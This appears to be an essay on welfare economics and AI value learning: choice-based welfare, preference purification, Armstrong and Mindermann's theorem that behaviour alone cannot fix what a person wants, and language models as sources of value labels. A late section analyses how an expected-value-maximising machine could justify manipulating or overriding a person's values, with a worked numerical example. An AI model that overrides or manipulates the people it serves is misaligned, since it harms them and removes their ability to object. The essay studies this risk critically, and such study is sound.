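Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have studied people who choose in two steps, first striking out some options by one criterion and then picking from the rest by another. They too argue that judgements about welfare should rest on a model of the procedure. An example shows how far such a model can depart from P*. Suppose Ruth makes these choices among keyboards A, B and C:

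| Offered | Chooses |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| B and C | B |
| A and C | C |
| A, B and C | A |

She never takes B when A is available, or C when B is available, so P* ranks A above B and B above C. When all three are available, A is the only option that is not improvable under P*.

But two simple criteria would produce the same choices. Ruth first rules out any keyboard if a cheaper one from the same maker is on offer, then picks the most comfortable of those left. B and C come from the same maker and B is cheaper, so she never picks C when B is on offer. She finds C the most comfortable, then A, then B. If the first step is only a shortcut, she would still like C best. If instead she resents paying a maker's higher price, that step expresses something she wants. The model identifies the two steps, but an economist still has to decide whether both express her preferences.

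### The dispute over brain data

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reject the use of neuroscience for this purpose. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argue that economic models describe choices, not the brain. If a model describes Ruth as maximising utility, a scan that found no utility in her head would not refute it. Psychologists ask different questions and need different concepts. They also think it isn't an economist's job to make people happier, as a therapist might try to do. When economists say that a policy improves someone's welfare, they mean that the person would choose its results.

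On this view, an economist can still study temptation, provided it shows up in choices. Gul and Pesendorfer had done so in 2001 with a model of how people choose between menus, such as a party with only fruit and a party with fruit and cake. The value of a menu A is

W(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

where u is what an option would be worth without temptation and v is how tempting it is. Say fruit has u = 5 and v = 0, and cake has u = 2 and v = 2. The fruit-only party is worth 5. At the other party she still eats fruit, because 5 is more than 2 + 2, but resisting the cake costs her 2, so that party is worth only 3. If v for cake rises to 4, she eats the cake and the party is worth 2. She would prefer the fruit-only party in both cases, and an economist can observe that preference without a scanner.

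In this model, Ruth maximises utility at every stage, even when she gives in. Bernheim and Rangel object that no model of this kind can explain why addicts call a choice a mistake while they are making it. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economics doesn't need to explain such remarks, because they aren't choices.

Colin Camerer finds that answer inadequate in extreme cases. If a child swallows poison, standard economics allows only two explanations, that the child made a mistake or that it preferred to die. He proposes a richer description with three neural systems, for liking, wanting and learning. He identifies liking with welfare, while wanting guides choice and learning ideally connects the two.

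Gul and Pesendorfer are persuasive about prediction, since a model of shopping can predict well without any account of neurons. Their argument is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's use of brain evidence. Economists already need to know which options a man was choosing between before they can interpret his choice, and whether he could see the written description affects what those options were. Camerer's proposal is more vulnerable to their objection because it replaces choice with a measure of pleasure.

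### The inner rational agent

A different criticism applies to any attempt to reconstruct what people would choose if they made no mistakes, an approach the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The shell distorts the agent's decisions, and the economist tries to see through it to what the agent really wants. Infante and colleagues know of no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

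Economists accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who pays more than she needs to is making a mistake. Most cases that interest behavioural economists have no such objective standard. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems unreasonable, but neither price is obviously wrong. In another experiment, office workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. That doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the rational choice.

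Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" with Joe's tastes and feelings but with perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, and then he can't settle by reasoning which is better. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So removing all of Joe's limitations need not remove the effect of the display.

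If a truly rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner has to make up a preference between cake and fruit, and it is hard to see why that invented preference should count as what Joe wanted all along. Hausman's own theory doesn't require a complete ranking. He treats a preference as a judgement that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. He agrees that such judgements must be transitive, but denies that sound reasoning always produces one.

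A defender might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective "System 2" that some psychologists distinguish from the fast, automatic "System 1". Infante and colleagues reply that System 2 evolved later and seems to help System 1 with difficult problems, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. But they think a model with two modes may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

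Infante and colleagues also criticise a statistical form of purification, which Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for doctors who must decide on behalf of unconscious patients. The method uses a patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments to estimate how far she overweights or underweights probabilities, then replaces her weights with the true probabilities. It would treat the common pattern of choices in the gambles that Allais put to Savage as an error about probability. Yet people know the probabilities, because the experimenter has told them. The step from 99 per cent to certainty matters more to them than the step from 10 to 11 per cent. Infante and colleagues have no objection if the doctor presents the result as a simplification needed to reach a decision, but they don't accept it as a discovery about the patient's mind.

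Their argument is weaker against P*. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends defining welfare by choice because this avoids assumptions about people's objectives that may be impossible to verify. If Joe notices both the cake and the fruit, P* doesn't rank them, much as SuperReasoner can't. Infante and colleagues reasonably find the unpruned ranking "rather unhelpful", but that ranking doesn't require an agent inside Joe who knows the answer.

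Hausman disputed Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's account of his position, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) they acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Thoma (2020) still considers the critique powerful. A later reply, *The econ within or the econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that purification needs only the structural kind, so nobody has to believe in a hidden reasoner. This answers the psychological objection but not the problem of the mugs, because a student could make her valuations consistent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or something in between.

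In 2026 studies by Bayle and colleagues and by Herweg and colleagues, people reconsidered their own choices. The results suggest that the case for purification depends on which rule the choices break. An economist who corrects circular preferences has some support from the people concerned, but one who corrects every departure from Savage's theory will often overrule choices that people stand by after seeing the conflict.

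## Why someone must still choose what counts as a mistake

Economists who disagree about whether to overrule a choice often agree on how the person made it. A complete account of the brain would not by itself end such disputes. Even if we had Ruth's whole decision process written out as a program, we would still have to assume something about what counts as a mistake before we could infer what she wants. The proof is almost the same as the one for her behaviour.

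### The same result for algorithms

A planner is only a map from reward functions to policies, so it leaves out the steps in between. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* puts those steps back by replacing planners with algorithms, and then argues that the impossibility result survives:

1. Take all the algorithms that accept a reward function and return a policy. Some of them return the same policies by different steps.
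2. Group together the algorithms that return the same policy for every reward function. Each group corresponds to one planner, so a planner is a class of equivalent algorithms.
3. Pick any policy and any reward function. By Theorem 1, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, and so does every algorithm in the planner's group.
4. Every reward function is therefore still compatible with the policy.

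The same trick works even if an observer has a perfect scan of Ruth's brain and can reject any algorithm that takes different steps. Armstrong does not spell out this case. Let B be the exact program that Ruth's brain runs, and consider a second program that accepts a reward function, ignores it, and returns the code of B. Whatever reward function we feed in, the result matches Ruth's brain in both its steps and the actions it produces. Similarly, if some program turns a reward function R into B, then a program that first reverses the sign of its input turns −R into B.

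Even if we can see inside B, we need a rule for interpreting what we find there. Suppose part of B stores how much Ruth likes various things, and the rest of B reads it before acting. Most people would say that her reward function is whatever that part stores. They may well be right, but the rule they are applying is not written in B. Armstrong once told a reader that preferences are an interpretation of a system and not a fact about it. The reader objected that people know their own preferences, so a perfect simulation of a brain would have to contain that knowledge. Armstrong answered that goals and rationality together contain more information than behaviour does, and that an observer with access to the brain would still need somebody to label some of its parts. The reader came to agree that somebody would have to specify which part of the simulation has the values.

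Knowing how an agent's components are connected does let us state assumptions that we couldn't state about a list of actions. In the chocolate-bar model of *Anchoring vs taste*, Armstrong assumes that a variable is not part of the agent's reward function if the component that models the question does not pass that variable to the component that assesses value. Under this assumption, anchoring counts as a bias and the liking for nuts counts as a taste.

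Armstrong also describes a second agent that names the same prices but passes along the anchor and not the nuts, which reverses the verdicts. He accepts the reversed verdicts, though he would not call this agent human. A single sentence classifies all four influences, which supports his hope that the assumptions can be light once we look inside the agent.

### What an assumption adds

Two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy also predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative odds. *Normative assumptions* describes a normative assumption as an extra update that does change them. Suppose Ruth says the next morning that she regrets the cake. The endorsed pair and the same pair with both signs flipped both predicted this, so the odds between them stay the same. Somebody who trusts her regrets could add a rule that multiplies the odds in favour of the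 endorsed pair by 20. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 would have the same effect, but an update is sometimes easier to compute than the matching prior.

A sensible assumption about what someone values can still leave open whether she is rational. In Armstrong's example, a woman has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Her words alone don't show which gift she values more, because she may simply like saying them on those occasions. If we assume that expressions of regret are truthful, she values the sword more. But she could still be perfectly anti-rational, meaning that she wants to lie about preferring the sword and tells the truth because she always acts against her own goals.

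Armstrong's remedy is to let the woman influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is pleased with it, one rational planner explains both acts. The alternative is a planner that is rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech. That is more complicated, so simplicity can now help us choose between the explanations, which it couldn't before. But expressions of regret or pleasure are not always sincere. The woman may just be thanking a formal relative. Once the assumption that such statements are truthful has to list the occasions on which it applies, it becomes complicated too, and simplicity is again much less helpful.

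### How far this is Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without a further premise. Calling the party cake a mistake likewise requires a standard for judging Ruth's choice, and neither her actions nor her neurons provide one. Experiments can't decide between standards either, because the five accounts of Ruth's behaviour will always make the same predictions. Physicists also make assumptions that go beyond their data, but a wrong one tends to produce a failed prediction eventually.

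Hume's argument suits the word "want" less well. On most views, it is a fact about Ruth that she wants to lose weight, and this fact implies nothing about what ought to happen. The theorem concerns the step from what she does to what she wants. Hume's argument applies most directly to the next step, from what she wants to what ought to happen. We can know what a burglar wants, for example, and still doubt that he should have it.

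Armstrong holds that normative assumptions are neither correct nor incorrect, because they help define a person's reward function. We can only judge for ourselves whether they define it well. A reader objected that this assumes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what anybody thinks. A realist could accept the theorem and still maintain that Ruth really wants one thing and not another, so that an assumption about her can be false even if no observation would ever reveal it. I don't think the theorem supports either side, and whoever builds an assistant for Ruth has to choose an assumption in both cases.

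### Five candidates

The table applies five assumptions to the number Ruth writes down before pricing a keyboard. Each assumption also leads to at least one answer that few people would accept.

| Assumption | How it classes anchoring | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input is an error if it enters a module that has nothing to do with emotion | Error if the number enters through Need or Sim; weak evidence of a preference if it enters through Emo | A scream in the street frightens Ruth into offering twice as much. It acts through her feelings, so the rule does not class it as error |
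| The self-model is right | Error if her model of her own values leaves the number out | A man who grew up ashamed of his attraction to men has an attraction that is an error |
| Regret marks error | Error only if she learns of the influence and regrets the price | Somebody who regrets everything she does has never made a good choice |
| Calm choices count for more | No verdict, because she is calm when she writes the number down | A wife who can admit only in anger that she wants to leave does not really want to |
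| Limited computation excuses a choice | A reasonable shortcut, if starting from the number saves effort | Eating all the sugar one can find made sense when food was scarce, so overeating is no mistake |

The scream shows that passing through emotion is a poor test by itself. In a subtler case, cheerful music in the shop lifts Ruth's mood and she offers $10 more for the keyboard. Some of that $10 may be a fair price for a pleasant afternoon, but she will use the keyboard at home, without the music. The deciding factor seems to be whether her feeling is about the keyboard, and an arrow into Emo on a diagram doesn't show that.

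*Choice begets regret*, which describes itself as speculative, argues that people with more options predictably feel more regret, even when they are better off. Its example is a subsistence farmers' child who would have preferred to be a lawyer. He never had that option, so failing to become one does not reflect badly on him. If regret marked error, he would make fewer errors than someone with a hundred careers to choose from, just because he had fewer options. An assistant that treated regret as error could spare Ruth all regret by showing her only one keyboard, and Armstrong himself warns against building a mere "regret-minimiser".

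People dispute the rule about calmness too. When Armstrong wrote that calm private speech is closer to our true preferences than emotional public speech, one reader replied that this did not match their experience. Some people do say things they don't mean when upset, but others use the excitement to say what they would otherwise hold back.

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong proposes a set of cases that any collection of assumptions should get right. In these cases, people offer different prices for chocolates because of a number they have just considered, because the seller is rude, or because one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. Nearly everybody calls the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference. Armstrong expects people to disagree about the effect of rudeness, though he did not run the experiment. The assumptions in the table also lead to different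 conclusions about it. The rule about irrelevant inputs does not classify it as a bias, because rudeness acts through emotion. But Ruth might regret her low offer when she hears how good the chocolates were. How her self-model classifies the effect depends on whether she thinks rude people deserve her custom.

It may be fairly easy to write rules that reproduce the judgments people share about what counts as a mistake. Where people disagree, their judgments require different rules, and choosing between those rules means taking a side.

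### How much somebody has to supply

Armstrong and Mindermann think that people must share some assumptions already, since they judge each other's rationality all the time and often reach the same verdict. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so they cannot have got those verdicts from behaviour and a taste for simplicity alone. The assumptions feel slight because using them takes no effort. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to social skills, which seem simple to most people and are very hard to write down as an algorithm. (Roboticists know this as Moravec's paradox.)

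Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that these judgements could easily have come out differently. Besides the differences between Americans and Indians and the dispute over Allais's gambles, they cite work on how basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures. They also cite a 1983 study by Schuman and Ludwig as evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. Ruth, for example, might give one answer about whether the cake was a mistake after being asked if people should keep their promises to themselves, and another after being asked if life is too short to refuse cake. They conclude that any division of her behaviour into wants and errors reflects whoever made it, including that person's culture, temperament and recent history. This is also why they don't simply adopt Ruth's own assessment.

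The argument shows that judgements about what counts as a mistake vary, but not how much of the variation matters. People who disagree about whether the common choices in Allais's gambles are mistakes can still agree that it is a mistake to let a wheel of fortune sway an estimate. If most of everyday life is as easy to agree on as the wheel, a modest set of assumptions would cover much of it.

Armstrong illustrates the pessimistic case with a thought experiment. An alien studying humans notices that they speak differently in public than in private, and differently when excited than when calm. Her own species is sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes humans are too. She finds plenty of evidence for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but they also obey them, which fits the praise. When somebody calmly takes her aside to explain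 her error, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. If people then shout the correction in a public square, it sounds forced, and she concludes, correctly, that emotional speech is insincere when it is planned, which makes her harder to correct.

The story came out of an exchange with Rohin Shah, who was surprised that a very intelligent being could fail to learn how another species thinks. He expected such a being to make that its first task and to act very cautiously until it had finished. After reading the story, he said the alien's confidence was what surprised him, because he would have expected her to be paralysed by doubt. Armstrong answered that her predictions might be excellent, better than people's predictions about themselves. That success would give her no reason to doubt her reading of what people want.

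Another reader suggested ignoring speech and watching how people trade and spend energy. Armstrong objected that the alien would see countless profitable trades that nobody makes, and might infer that people do not want to be rich. The reader replied that ants like sugar, yet nobody expects every ant within ten miles to head for a spill on the kitchen counter, because most don't know about it. Armstrong agreed, and pointed out that the alien then has to distinguish ignorance from indifference and from an inability to plan.

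Armstrong's thought experiment shows how an assumption about which evidence to trust can lead someone to dismiss the evidence against it. It does not show that learning is impossible in practice, because Armstrong made up the alien's starting point and arranged for every correction to fail. Shah's caution is the natural defence against such an assumption, but even a cautious alien needs some idea of what would count as finding out that she was wrong.

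### Would a good learner find preferences anyway?

Some people expect the problem to shrink as machines get better at learning, because "preference" may be so useful for predicting people that any capable learner would arrive at the concept. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* calls the ability to understand other minds "table stakes" for any serious artificial general intelligence. On this view, the system's model of the world will contain a representation of human values, which its designers can point to instead of defining values from scratch.

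*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* doubts that training a system for prediction will lead it to human values. Values belong to a narrow level of description, more abstract than cells and less abstract than population statistics, and a system scored only on its predictions will tend to move to a lower level if it has the resources. The level matters in new situations. Until now, a person who wants to be healthy and a person who wants to preserve her organs as they are have wanted the same medicines. If machines could replace their failing organs, the first might be glad to accept, but the second would refuse.

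A reader objected that a traveller who makes an honest effort can learn what foreigners value, even though people's brains differ in how they encode the world. The reader thought the difficulty was just generalisation, extending a pattern correctly to new cases, which engineers have to solve anyway. The post's author replied that generalisation always depends on something besides the data. Image classifiers do better on new pictures when their training favours smooth boundaries between categories, but only because somebody knew that the real boundaries are mostly smooth. Likewise, something has to pick out the extension we would call "human values" from all the others that fit the data.

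I find the optimists persuasive about learning the concepts of wants and mistakes. People talk about both constantly, so a system that predicts people well will need to represent them. But it would learn how people use the words, including where they disagree. It might predict that Ruth's friends will call the cake a mistake, that her host will not, and that Ruth will agree with whoever spoke to her last. Those predictions don't settle whether an assistant should order the cake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates the descriptive from the normative commitments of preference-based approaches, and a good learner could satisfy all the descriptive ones without addressing the normative ones.

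*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* also accepts that a machine that learns values needs at least a definition of "human values", and proposes taking it from evolutionary psychology. We would then not have to write a list of rules by hand, but we would have to explain which evolved drives to honour. Armstrong and Mindermann are surely right that people's goals are not the same as evolution's, and an evolved liking for sugar is part of Ruth's problem.

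### What language models already supply

Language models change the practical side of this problem because they learn from text in which people call each other silly, apologise, forgive, give advice and explain anchoring to students. LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, and most recorded human judgements about error are certainly in language. Armstrong has long said that a learner needs examples labelled with what a person wanted and where she failed. Ordinary writing is full of such labels. Shah thought that even GPT-3, from 2020, contained a great deal of knowledge about human values, possibly more than he had.

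This does not contradict the theorem, because we still have to assume that the words are honest labels. Writing is behaviour, and it is fully consistent with every author meaning the opposite of what they write. The assumption is easy to accept, and it replaces thousands of smaller ones that would have been too tedious to write down.

The three chocolate sellers suggest a way to test how good the labels are. One could ask a model whether the influence of the number, the rudeness and the taste each count as a mistake, vary the order and wording of the questions, and compare its answers with those of people from several countries. Agreement on the number and the taste would be weak evidence, since textbooks discuss anchoring at length. Influences that no textbook describes would be a better test. The 2026 experiments in which people reconsidered their own choices offer a harder comparison.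 People disowned some of their violations and stood by others, so a model that gave one firm answer for all of them would not match their judgments.

Even a model that passed every such test would have learned the judgements of particular people at a particular time. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A model trained only on earlier textbooks would probably have classed the ashamed man's attraction as a malfunction, which would have matched expert opinion at the time. Engineers who use a language model to decide what counts as a mistake are therefore choosing whose judgements to adopt, even if they don't realise it. They may then change those judgements by training the model on ratings or rewards.

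### What each mistake costs

An assistant can mistake something Ruth wants for an error, or mistake an error for something she wants. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper analyses the danger of the first mistake, which they call *overriding* a person's reward function.

Suppose a machine can either leave Ruth alone or change her, by anything from a manipulative advertisement to brain surgery, so that she perfectly pursues some other reward function S instead of her own, R. Her policy covers every situation, so it includes what she does after the change. Three descriptions of her all fit that policy:

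- She is rational throughout, and wants R if the machine leaves her alone and S if it changes her.
- The change destroys her rationality, but by coincidence it makes her do exactly what she would by then have wanted.
- She wants R throughout, and the change forces her to act against it.

The third description captures what most people mean by manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann make it precise using regret, a technical term for the shortfall from the best possible result. The machine overrides Ruth when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret, measured by R. This test separates manipulative advertisements from informative ones, but it depends on R. If the machine has wrongly treated Ruth's love of cake as an error, R leaves it out, and persuading her to give up cake for good will count as help.

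A machine that maximises expected value also has a reason to override people. Let ε be the small probability it gives to the first two descriptions, on which the changed Ruth really does want S. Changing her is then worth

ε × (the most that S can yield) + (1 − ε) × (what the changed Ruth gets by the standard of R)

The machine chooses S, so it can choose something very easy to satisfy. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruth is rational and gets 10 when the machine leaves her alone. Sitting in a certain chair could score 100 under S and lower her score under R by only half a point. If ε is 1 per cent, changing her is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so the machine changes her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny probability of an enormous reward outweighs everything else.

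If Ruth is not fully rational, the machine seems to have a reason to override her even without the doubt about S. Suppose she gets only 7 when left alone, because of her lapses, but would get 10 if the machine turned her into a perfect maximiser of R. The more of her behaviour the machine classes as error, the more it seems to gain by taking over. The definition also has no neutral option, because a machine that leaves Ruth as irrational as it found her leaves her with high regret, and so counts as overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would appeal to here.

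The opposite mistake causes harm more slowly. The paper's example is a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy, and concludes that they really like the products. An assistant that treated Ruth's lapses as preferences would order cake for every party, watch her eat it, and become more confident that she wants it. If eating cake strengthens the habit, as taking a drug does in Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction, the assistant will help cause the behavior it treats as evidence of her preferences.

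Which mistake is worse depends mainly on whether the person can undo it. Ruth can tell the assistant to stop ordering cake before she has lost much. An addict whose assistant keeps him supplied may never tell it to stop. Overriding the person is the worse mistake when it removes their ability to object, or when the machine treats their objection as another symptom.

### Keeping several readings open

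The obvious precaution is to avoid settling on one classification too early. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with a babysitting robot. Its designers tell it to maximise the mother's utility function, which it does not know but can try to learn. At first it thinks she wants it to take the children to the park, but when she barricades the door and screams at it not to, it revises its opinion and stays at home.

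The robot gets this right because it assumes that people scream to object to what they don't want. A robot that counted only calm statements would ignore the scream, and one that assumed the mother was anti-rational would set off for the park. Uncertainty about the goal helps only if the assumptions about the planner are roughly right, so it makes sense to consider several possible assumptions about the planner too.

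For Ruth's next party, an assistant might have an option that does reasonably well on either reading. These values are invented:

| | She wants the cake | The cake is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cake within reach | 1 | −1 |
| No cake | −1 | 1 |
| Cake in the kitchen, for anyone who asks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Putting the cake in the kitchen has the highest expected value as long as the probability that Ruth wants it is between about 18 and 89 per cent, so the assistant can act sensibly without deciding whether she does. This works because the table leaves out the possibility that Ruth hates getting what everyone thinks she wants. In that case, every score would change sign, and the kitchen would score −0.8 or −0.6. If we include that possibility, the earlier result that no plan is safe against every reward function applies again, so somebody has to decide which readings are reasonable enough to keep.

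The reader who saw the whole difficulty as one of generalisation proposed a procedure for narrowing down the possible readings. The machine finds every reading that seems reasonable, constructs cases on which they disagree, and asks people about those cases until it is fairly sure what they want. Here it might ask Ruth whether she would mind if the cake were in another room. Shah suggested something similar for when people's answers depend on how a question is worded. The machine should ask people how they would like to be asked, and if that fails too, it can choose at random or take an average.

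Armstrong doubts that a machine could learn people's values by asking questions unless it already knew a good deal about those values. The machine would have to judge when to ask. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is a tedious question unless a cat is between the robot and the wall. It would also have to avoid steering the answer, which is hard for a system that can predict what each phrasing will produce. One commenter on his research agenda trusts questions about how to reason even less, because people often give answers that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out.

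Even well-chosen questions may not settle how a machine should interpret some of a person's values. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers only the last of these really difficult. His example is an elected leader who begins to behave like an autocrat. People have views about resisting tyranny and about accepting election results, and this case involves both. Since they have never considered it, they have no preference about it yet, and asking them may create one instead of revealing it. He would therefore steer away from futures so strange that our moral categories break down, because he thinks such futures are more likely to bring a large loss than a large gain.
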